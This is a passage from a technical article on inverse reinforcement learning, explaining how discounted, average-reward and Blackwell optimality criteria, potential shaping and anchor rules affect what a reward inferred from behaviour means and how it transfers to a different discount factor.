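# How the choice of discounting changes what a reward inferred from behaviour means

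## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and three ways to weigh the future

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's apparent goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a computer program. An observer records the agent's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent can take. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and a program learns by trial and error how to collect them.

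In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a cost function by observing the controls that minimise it, and in the 1970s economists tried to infer utility functions from observed decisions, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. Economists have a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) finds that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics from separate starting points.

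Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about time. A choice made today changes what the agent can collect tomorrow, so the observer has to assume how the agent weighs later rewards against immediate ones before any choice can count as evidence. Most work fixes this weighting in advance. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, describe earlier methods as assuming an expert who discounts the future by a factor the observer already knows. They instead assume an expert who cares only about the long-run average reward. A third option is Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, which requires a choice to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

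### States, actions and a fork

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for the step from state s to next state s′ by action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

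Many papers drop s′ and write R(s, a), averaging over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two forms are interchangeable only for a fixed transition function. A reward meant for use in an environment with different transitions therefore has to keep s′.

An agent makes a single choice among three actions. "Spend" pays 3 now and leads to a state that pays 1 per period for ever. "Save" pays nothing now and leads to a state that pays 2 per period for ever. "Save with bonus" pays 1 now and leads to the same state as "Save". Which action is best depends on how the agent weighs future rewards.

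### The three criteria

The answer depends on how the agent adds up a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. A discounting agent with discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, values a policy π from state s at

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value when the agent starts in s and follows π. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. A policy is optimal for γ if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

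A discount factor can describe something real. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list a preference for earlier rewards, an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per period, and a chance of 1 − γ at each step that everything stops for reasons outside the agent's control. They distinguish these cases from artificial discounting, where a programmer adds γ to keep an infinite sum finite and make learning algorithms converge. An observer should care about the difference because only a real discount factor is a fact about the agent or its surroundings, with a correct value for her to find.

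The second criterion does without γ. An average-reward agent ranks policies by

g(s) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) ],

which the literature calls the gain. It is tempting to treat this as discounting with γ set to 1, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, class averaging as an alternative to discounting and exclude it from their general family of discount functions. One consequence is severe: the gain leaves out anything the agent collects in a finite stretch of time, however large.

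Blackwell optimality, which dates from 1962, uses discounting but does not specify a rate. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every γ from that threshold up to 1.

### The fork worked forwards

Receiving 1 per period forever, starting next period, has a discounted value of x = γ/(1 − γ). Spending is worth 3 + x, saving without the bonus is worth 2x, and saving with the bonus is worth 1 + 2x.

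| Action | Pays now | Pays per period later | Worth at γ = 0.5 | Worth at γ = 2/3 | Worth at γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Save | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Save with bonus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 2 |

Plain saving is always worth exactly 1 less than saving with the bonus, so a discounting agent never chooses it and only has to compare spending with the bonus. Compared with spending, taking the bonus gives up 2 now for an extra 1 in every later period, a return of 50% per period. The agent takes the bonus when x exceeds 2, which happens when γ exceeds 2/3, and spends when γ is below 2/3. A γ of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50%, the same as the return on the bonus.

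An average-reward agent rejects spending, since 1 is less than 2, but it cannot choose between the bonus path and the plain path. Over the first T periods, the bonus path averages 2 − 1/T and the plain path 2 − 2/T. The gap of 1/T shrinks to zero as T grows, and would do so even if the bonus were a million. The problem is worse in tasks that end. Modellers usually represent the end as a final state that gives zero reward forever, and Dewanto and Gallagher observe that every policy then has a gain of zero, so the criterion cannot rank policies.

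The Blackwell criterion picks the bonus, because the bonus is best for every γ above 2/3. Every finite process has such a threshold, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the standard proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Since a finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stops changing above some γ below 1. At the fork, the value of the bonus minus the value of spending is (3γ − 2)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at γ = 2/3.

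Grand-Clément and Petrik also define the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. The definition needs the word "every" because at γ = 2/3 exactly, the bonus is already optimal but ties with spending, which is not Blackwell-optimal. Being optimal for γ guarantees Blackwell optimality only when γ is above 2/3. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible gain, but a policy can have the highest gain without being Blackwell-optimal, as plain saving does.

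Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the average criterion "often too asymptotic" and rank it as the least strict in a series of criteria, with Blackwell optimality the strictest. The next criterion after the average is bias, the total by which reward from a given starting state exceeds or falls short of the gain. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses bias to choose among policies with equal gains. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of tie-breaking to training models to reason. It adopts Blackwell optimality because this criterion selects, among the policies that succeed most often, the one with the shortest responses.

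This selectivity makes Blackwell optimality sensitive to tiny changes in reward. Boone and Tuynman build an example similar to the fork, with two policies that both earn 2 per period in the long run, one of which also collects an immediate 3. If the other policy earned 2 + θ per period, any positive θ would reverse the choice, and no amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly zero. Likewise, if plain saving in the fork earned 2.001 per period instead of 2, it would become the Blackwell-optimal choice. The Blackwell discount factor would jump from 2/3 to about 0.999, so almost any agent one might meet would still take the bonus.

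### Running the inference backwards

To infer rewards from a choice, an observer needs a behaviour model, which Skalse and Abate define as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. She infers the rewards by inverting that function. The model includes the transition probabilities and how the agent weighs the future, so if she changes her assumption about γ, she inverts a different function.

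The simplest model is the strict optimiser, which only ever takes the best action. For a discounting agent, "best" refers to the quantity

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ × (the highest Q available in s′) ],

the value of taking action a now and acting perfectly ever after. This model has two weaknesses. People make mistakes, and a single slip contradicts it. It also squeezes very little out of the data, because seeing the best action does not tell the observer how much better it was. Cao and colleagues mention the extreme case: if the reward is the same constant everywhere, every action is optimal, so a constant reward "explains" any behaviour whatever.

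Noisy models do better on both counts. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. A soft-optimal agent gets to a similar place by another route. It maximises the discounted sum of R + λH, where H is the entropy of its own choice, a measure of randomness that is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all are equally likely. Its policy is

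π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / λ ),

in which V_soft(s) is the best value attainable from s with the bonus for randomness included, and Q_soft(s, a) is the value of starting with a. As λ falls towards zero the agent turns into a strict optimiser.

The two noisy models differ in how the agent values an action. The Boltzmann-rational agent assumes it will act optimally afterwards, while the soft-optimal agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect optimiser takes the faster route, but someone who might miss a connection has reason to take the direct train. The soft-optimal model roughly captures this.

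Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would want a bonus for randomness. Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. They assume that the agent optimises exactly, but that each option carries a passing attraction or annoyance that the observer cannot see, so the agent's choices look random from outside. If these hidden shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choice probabilities are identical to the soft-optimal ones. An observer cannot tell from the data which explanation is true, and for most of what follows it makes no difference.

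At the fork, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the soft-optimal agent spends 67% of the time, takes the bonus 24% of the time and saves without it 9% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it takes the bonus 73% of the time, saves without it 27% of the time and spends about once in 1,500 visits. (A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would do the same here, because no choices remain after the first.) These frequencies are more informative than "spend" alone because they show how close the other options came to being chosen. The model does not have to discount. Wu and colleagues keep the entropy bonus but replace the discounted sum with the long-run average.

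### What the reward is for

How much the choice of discounting matters depends on what the observer means to do with her answer.

The observer may only want to predict the same agent in the same world, or to build a machine that imitates it. Skalse and Abate note that, for imitation, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real preferences, so long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. Even a wrong discount factor need not prevent this. Suppose the observer sees the 67, 24 and 9 per cent produced with γ = 0.5, and assumes an agent with no foresight at all, γ = 0. She will conclude that spending, taking the bonus and plain saving bring immediate rewards of 4, 3 and 2, or any three numbers with the same gaps. The true rewards are 3, 1 and 0, but her model still reproduces the percentages perfectly, because the immediate rewards she infers include the discounted value of what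 follows. The same method works for any soft-optimal agent. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probability always gives a perfect fit. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. But if the observer requires the reward to follow some simple formula, a wrong γ may fit worse, because the formula may not allow the rewards that would make up for the error.

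Predicting the agent's behaviour in a changed world is harder. If the later payments at the fork disappear, leaving only the first, the true agent values its options at 3, 1 and 0 and chooses to spend 84% of the time. The observer who assumed γ = 0 expects no change and still predicts 67%. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that decision rules estimated under one policy will change when the policy does. Rawat and Rust describe a study whose purpose was this kind of prediction. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with too little variation to show the effect of a cut, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences and simulated the alternatives. The survey's cautionary example is a self-driving car that may drive well in town but fail on country roads because its designers inferred rewards from city traffic without separating preferences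 from the way that traffic moves.

The last use of an inferred reward is to say what the agent wants. A helper acting on someone's behalf needs to know this, and so does an economist asking whether a tax reform leaves people better off, as the Danish study did. A model can fit the agent's choices perfectly and still get this wrong. The observer who assumed γ = 0 estimates the immediate advantage of spending over plain saving at 2, when it is 3. Under her model, the agent's choices also give no evidence about whether it values a later income of 2 per period more than one of 1, although that difference roughly doubles how often it saves, from 16% of the time to about a third, with or without the bonus. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of the contrast for the noisy models. If the model is right, the ambiguity that the data leave in the reward does no harm as long as the transitions and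 the discount factor stay the same, but this is not guaranteed once either changes.

The observer above saw how often the agent chose each action. An observer of a strict optimiser has less information, because the agent only ever takes its best action. Suppose that action is "spend". Someone who already knew the payments, and knew that the agent discounts, could infer that its γ is at most 2/3. But the observer is trying to infer the payments. An impatient agent facing the rewards in the table would spend, and so would a patient one with γ = 0.9 that got 30 from spending instead of 3. An average-reward agent would spend if the income afterwards were at least as good as the income from saving, whatever the first payment was. The observer can't tell from "spend" alone which of these agents it is watching.

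## What a discounting agent's choices reveal

Once the observer assumes a discount factor, the agent's choice to spend becomes evidence about the payments. How much evidence it gives depends on whether the agent always takes its best action or only tends to.

### A strict optimiser gives only inequalities

Suppose the observer knows the layout of the fork but none of the payments. If a strict optimiser with discount factor γ spends rather than saving with the bonus, then

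(up-front pay from spending − up-front pay from the bonus path) ≥ γ/(1 − γ) × (later income from the bonus path − later income from spending).

The multiplier is the discounted value of 1 per period for ever, and so the reciprocal of the interest rate.

| γ | Interest rate per period | Multiplier | Most that saving can add to each later period, if spending pays 2 more up front |
|---|---|---|---|
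| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 19 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 | 0.02 |

An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes that the agent's gain was worth at least one period of the extra income it gave up. If she assumes γ = 0.99, she concludes from the same choice that the gain was worth at least 99 periods of that income.

The inequality also puts no upper limit on the advantage of spending. It holds even if spending gives a million more up front, or if spending also brings the better income later.

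Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The case where rewards depend only on the current state is the easiest to follow, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the definition of an optimal policy. The agent collects the same immediate reward whichever action it takes, so only the destination matters. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the chosen action leads to states at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to. Those values depend on the rewards through V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards, P holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy and I is the identity matrix. The condition for each alternative action a is therefore

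(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

with one linear inequality for each state and each rejected action. Doubling every reward preserves all of them, and the constant reward from earlier satisfies them trivially.

A reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else is just as uninformative, because it makes any observed behaviour optimal. (Cao and colleagues let the positive reward differ between states, but that can fail, because an agent may give up a small reward in one state to reach a larger one in another.) To choose among the many solutions, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that makes the observed policy beat the next-best alternative by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the rewards of most states to zero. Both choices are sensible guesses about what rewards tend to look like, but the agent's behaviour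 doesn't support either.

### A soft-optimal agent leaves one free number per state

A soft-optimal agent takes every action some of the time, so an observer who watches for long enough can estimate each probability π(a|s) as closely as she likes. Suppose she has done so, and also knows the transition function, γ and λ. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal choice rule gives

λ log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s),

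where f is the unknown reward and v(s) is the agent's value in state s, including its bonus for randomness. She knows the left-hand side. Moving the reward to one side gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that v can be any function. For each choice of v, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with v as the value function, and the formula above gives that reward.

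The rearrangement already shows that there can't be more than one. It remains to check that a reward built from an arbitrary v really does give the agent that v as its value function. The true value function V of a soft-optimal agent satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( (f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]) / λ ).

Substitute the formula for f and write g(s) for the gap (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

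exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average. Let M be the largest gap in any state. No term in the average can exceed exp(γM), so in the state where the gap equals M, M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, so V equals v and the choice rule returns the observed policy.

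Counting the unknowns gives the same answer less formally. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. In a world of ten places with four moves each, the observer has 30 independent numbers from which to find 40 rewards, so 10 degrees of freedom remain. More observations make the 30 numbers more precise but don't reduce this gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity does not come from assuming finitely many of them. An observer who doesn't know λ is slightly worse off, because she can recover at most the ratio of reward to λ.

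The policy determines λ log π(a|s), which equals Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), the advantage of the action. At the fork with γ = 0.5, the frequencies of 67, 24 and 9 per cent give advantages of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The observer can be certain of the gaps of 1 between them, but she can't tell whether a gap comes from money paid at once or from later income. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) makes this point about adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from an imitator's. At its ideal solution, in a world without chance, the classifier recovers the advantage, which an economist could have calculated directly from the choice frequencies.

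### A world with two places

In each period, an agent chooses which of two places, x or y, to be in next, and the move always succeeds. Wherever it is, it chooses y 80% of the time and x 20%. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The advantages are log 0.8 = −0.22 for choosing y and log 0.2 = −1.61 for choosing x.

The observer may pick any two numbers for v(x) and v(y). The table gives the rewards for two choices.

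| Step | Frequency | Reward if v(x) = v(y) = 0 | Reward if v(x) = 0 and v(y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at x | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from x to y | 80% | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Stay at y | 80% | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Move from y to x | 20% | −1.61 | 0.39 |

With v = 0, choosing y earns a higher reward than choosing x from either place, and the agent favours the action with the higher reward. With v(y) = 2, leaving y earns the highest reward of any step, yet the agent at y leaves only one time in five. Leaving earns 0.39 and takes it to x, where the future value is 0, for a total of 0.39. Staying earns −0.02 and keeps it at y, where the discounted future value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for a total of 1.78. The difference of 1.39 is the logarithm of 4, as odds of four to one in favour of staying require.

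Under the first set of rewards the agent likes going to y, while under the second it dislikes what happens at x, where every available step has a reward of -1.61 or lower. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe the general problem in similar terms in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, noting that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. Observing this agent for longer would not show which set is correct, because both predict exactly the same frequencies.

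### Potential shaping

The difference between the two columns has a name from another part of the field. Programmers who train agents often add hints to the reward, such as a small payment for getting closer to the goal, and a careless hint can change what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to hints that lacked a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state, and adds

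γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for stepping from s to s′. This is potential shaping.

Adding the shaping term is safe because all the additions between the two ends of a path cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with climbing a hill, where the change in potential energy depends on the heights at the two ends and not on the route. After T steps, the additions total γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so cannot be changed by anything the agent does. The argument does not depend on the transition function, so it holds in every environment. However, the γ in the shaping term must be the agent's own, or neighbouring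 terms no longer cancel.

If we set Φ = −v, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes λ log π(a|s), the log-policy term, plus a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. In the two-place world, shaping the left-hand column of rewards with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −2 gives the right-hand column. Setting v to a constant c adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so an observer who sees only behaviour cannot determine the reward's zero point.

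The converse also holds. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in dynamic discrete choice, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a shaping term. For a soft-optimal agent in a known environment, shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity in a reward of the form R(s, a). A reward that also depends on the next state s′ is ambiguous in one more way. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the agent treats them alike.

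For a strict optimiser, shaping is not the only source of ambiguity in the reward. Lowering the reward for an action the agent never takes leaves its behaviour unchanged, even if the change is not a shaping term. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policies under every possible transition function, which is a stronger requirement than preserving behaviour in one environment. Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that wherever the agent could move from one state to either of two others, different actions can take it to each.

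### The myopic reading

In many methods, the observer never chooses v. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a large family of algorithms, usually assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of the transitions along it. Cao and colleagues compare this assumption with the choice rule of a soft-optimal agent and conclude that it amounts to π(a|s) proportional to exp(f(s, a)), with λ = 1 and v constant. This is the short-sighted agent described earlier, which they call myopic.

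If an observer applies the formula step by step, the modelled agent is myopic, and in the two-place world the observer gets the v = 0 column or that column plus a constant. If she applies it to complete paths, the agent looks ahead, because an opening step becomes more likely when it leads to many high-reward continuations. In a world without randomness and with a fixed end date, this agent behaves exactly like a soft-optimal agent that does not discount. Kang's summary links the charge of myopia to environments with random transitions.

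The v = 0 rewards are the logarithms of the choice probabilities, so they always fit the behaviour perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when it searches over rewards of this type, is the same optimisation problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. An observer who reports such rewards as the agent's payoffs is only reporting the agent's choice probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

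### Rules for picking one reward

The observer has to add a rule from outside the data to pick a single reward from the family. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward but two different discount factors can also identify the reward up to a constant, but one agent ordinarily has only one discount factor.

Economists usually fix the pay for one action in each state, called the anchor. A common anchor, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), is doing nothing or keeping the status quo, with its pay set to zero or another known amount. If the anchor pays zero and λ = 1, the agent's value function satisfies

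v(s) = γE[v(s′) after taking the anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

This equation has exactly one solution for v, and the reward formula then gives the remaining rewards. In the two-place world, suppose staying put has zero reward in both places. Then v(x) = 0.9v(x) + 1.61, so v(x) is 16.09, and v(y) = 0.9v(y) + 0.22, so v(y) is 2.23. The reward must then be 13.86 for moving from x to y and −13.86 for moving back.

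Another observer might assume that choosing x gives no reward, whether the agent is arriving or staying. The same equation then makes v equal to 16.09 in both places, and choosing y gives a reward of 1.39 every time. The first observer inferred a large reward for reaching y and an equal penalty for leaving, while the second infers a modest reward in every period that the agent chooses y. The large reward is the discounted value of receiving 1.39 every period, 1.39/(1 − γ), with γ = 0.9, so it would be 139 if the first observer had assumed γ = 0.99. The reward of 1.39 would be the same at any γ, because this agent behaves identically in both places.

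*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor by fixing a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the original anchor, and using equal weights with an average of zero makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The average can also be set from data. For example, medical records of how patients fared under standard care could fix the average reward of that care. The version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning meant to recover rewards that carry over to new environments instead assumes that reward depends only on the current state.

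| Rule | Stay at x | Move from x to y | Stay at y | Move from y to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing x pays 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Staying put pays 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 |
| Rewards in each place sum to 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Pay depends only on the current place, and x pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Every row yields an agent that chooses y 80% of the time.

Kang correctly describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can represent any behaviour whichever anchor is chosen. For the same reason, no amount of choice data can show that an anchor is wrong. The anchor has to come from knowledge of the situation, such as a price on an invoice or an outside option whose reward is plainly zero.

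Some behaviour is inconsistent with the state-only rule. In the two-place world, the rule requires the agent to be equally likely to choose y from x and from y. If the agent moved from x to y 80% of the time but stayed at y only 60% of the time, no state-only reward would fit. When the rule does fit, it identifies the reward only under the further conditions Kang sets out. The transitions must be deterministic and link the states closely enough, and the training must reach its exact solution. With random transitions, a shaping term can remain even under a state-only rule, because different actions may lead to different mixtures of states with the same average potential.

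Relying on an anchor also makes estimates less accurate when the agent seldom takes the anchor action, because the observer then has little data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares its method, which learns from transitions after every action, with an earlier one that estimates values from anchor steps alone. With 200 simulated trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 2.60 for the earlier method and 0.91 for the new one. With 40 actions, the earlier method's error rose above 4, while the new one's stayed below 0.5. The anchor action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so the figures measure how well each method estimates when its assumption is true, not how much error a false anchor would cause.

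Shehab and colleagues choose the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. They study tasks with a known end date in which the reward may change from one step to the next, which leaves a free number for every state at every step. They first look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, keeping the reward constant for as many steps as one reward can explain before starting another, and they prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. In a second version, they look for rewards built from as few underlying features as possible. They assume that real rewards are mostly constant or built from few features, which fits a robot switching between tasks better than a person whose tastes change gradually.

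Knowing that the rewards stay the same over time helps the observer more here than in an endless task, because an end date lets the observer see the agent choose with less and less future ahead of it. Suppose the two-place world lasts for two decisions, with nothing of value afterwards. At the last decision the agent has no future to consider, so its odds of choosing each action depend only on immediate reward. At the decision before, the odds for the same choice also depend on how much better it is to make the last decision from y than from x. If the rewards have not changed in between, the observer can work out that value from the difference between the two sets of odds, and then recover the rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result and give the conditions that the transitions must meet.

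### When the choice of rule does not matter

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log-policy, used as if it were the reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For example, an agent that starts at y could stay there for ever, or leave for x and remain there. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, these plans are worth −2.23 and −16.09 under the v = 0 rewards, and −0.23 and −14.09 under the rewards with v(y) = 2. Staying is worth 13.86 more in both cases, because shaping adds the same 2 to the value of every plan from y.

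The observer can therefore rank plans for this agent without justifying an anchor or any other rule. But van der Laan and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, require the discount factor and the transitions to stay the same. If she wants to know what a more patient agent with the same rewards would do, or whether this agent is rewarded for leaving y, the answer depends on which reward she picked.

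## Using an inferred reward with a different discount factor

People usually infer a reward to use it beyond the agent it came from. An engineer may give it to a program that plans with a different discount factor. An economist may want to know what people with the same tastes but more patience would do. Or the observer may have assumed the wrong discount factor. In each case, someone infers a reward at one discount factor, γ, and uses it at another, γ′, where shaping terms for γ no longer cancel.

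### The leftover term

Take a shaping term for γ, then add and subtract γ′Φ(s′):

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is a proper shaping term for an agent with discount factor γ′, so it does not affect what that agent does. The leftover term, −(γ′ − γ)Φ(s′), does not cancel and acts as a real reward or penalty every time the agent arrives in s′. States with a high potential carry a penalty if γ′ is higher than γ and a bonus if it is lower. Only differences in potential between states matter, because a constant potential adds the same amount to every reward.

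A three-state example in Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows where the penalty comes from. An agent can travel from the first state to the third directly or through the second. Suppose the reward for entering the second state rises by γx, and the reward for leaving it one step later falls by x. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains 0.9x on entry and discounts the later loss of x to 0.9x, so the two changes cancel and its behaviour stays the same. An agent with γ′ = 0.99 gains the same 0.9x but discounts the loss only to 0.99x. It loses 0.09x on every visit, and if x is large enough it will avoid the second state altogether.

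The agent's choices at γ do not limit x. Multiplying Φ by ten makes the leftover term ten times as large but leaves the true reward unchanged, so the leftover can always outweigh the true reward.

Suppose the true reward in the two-place world is 0.5 for each step that ends at y and 0 for each step that ends at x, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10.

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
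|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from x to y | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Stay at y | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Move from y to x | 0 | −10 | −10 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers y under either reward. Under the shaped reward, staying at y forever is worth −0.5/0.1 = −5, while leaving for x and remaining there is worth −10. A planner with γ′ = 0.99 that is given the shaped reward leaves y, because staying is worth −0.5/0.01 = −50 and leaving still incurs a single penalty of 10. If it starts at x, it stays there.

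The identity gives the crossing point directly. At γ′, the shaped reward is equivalent to 0.5 − 10(γ′ − 0.9) for each step that ends at y, which reaches zero at γ′ = 0.95. Above that, the planner prefers x. For a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 the change is gradual:

| γ′ | Leftover for arriving at y | True reward plus leftover | How often the agent chooses y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4 | 4.5 | 99% |
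| 0.8 | +1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 40% |

Under the true reward, the agent would choose y 62% of the time at every discount factor. All the variation in the last column comes from the observer's choice of Φ. If Φ(y) were −10 instead, the preference would flip for impatient planners (γ′ below 0.85).

The smaller the change in discount factor, the larger the gap between Φ(y) and Φ(x) must be to cause a reversal. The gap has to exceed 0.5/(γ′ − 0.9), which is 10 at γ′ = 0.95 but 500 at γ′ = 0.901. A gap of 500 would mean a reward of 450.5 for moving to y and −500 for moving back, even though the true reward never exceeds 0.5. Such a reward is consistent with the data, but few observers would choose it.

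### Why no error in γ is small enough

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a behaviour model as robust to an error only if every reward the observer might infer has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward. The paper proves that a model is not robust in this sense to an error in the discount factor γ if potential shaping leaves the model's predicted behaviour unchanged and, in at least one state, the agent's action affects where it goes next. This result covers the models of strictly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents.

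Their proof relies on the leftover term. If actions matter anywhere, there is a state that some policies enter more often than others. Give that state a potential of X and every other state a potential of zero. When the discount factor changes from γ to γ′, the shaping adds

X × n × (γ − γ′) + a constant

to the value of a policy, where n is the discounted number of times the policy enters the state. The constant is the same for all policies, but n is not. A large enough X, positive or negative, therefore puts a policy that used to be worse ahead of one that used to be optimal.

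Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is strict. In this first paper, Skalse and Abate expected that two nearly equal discount factors would give similar policies, but left the question open. To answer it, they needed a way to measure how different two rewards are. Comparing rewards number by number does not work, because doubling a reward changes its numbers without changing the agent's decisions. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same step are also numerically close, but the first encourages the agent to take the step and the second discourages it.

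The 2024 paper uses a distance called STARC, which strips out the irrelevant differences first. For a given transition function and discount factor, take all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. Let c(R) be the smallest of these, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Divide c(R) by its own size to get s(R), or leave it alone if it is zero. The distance is then

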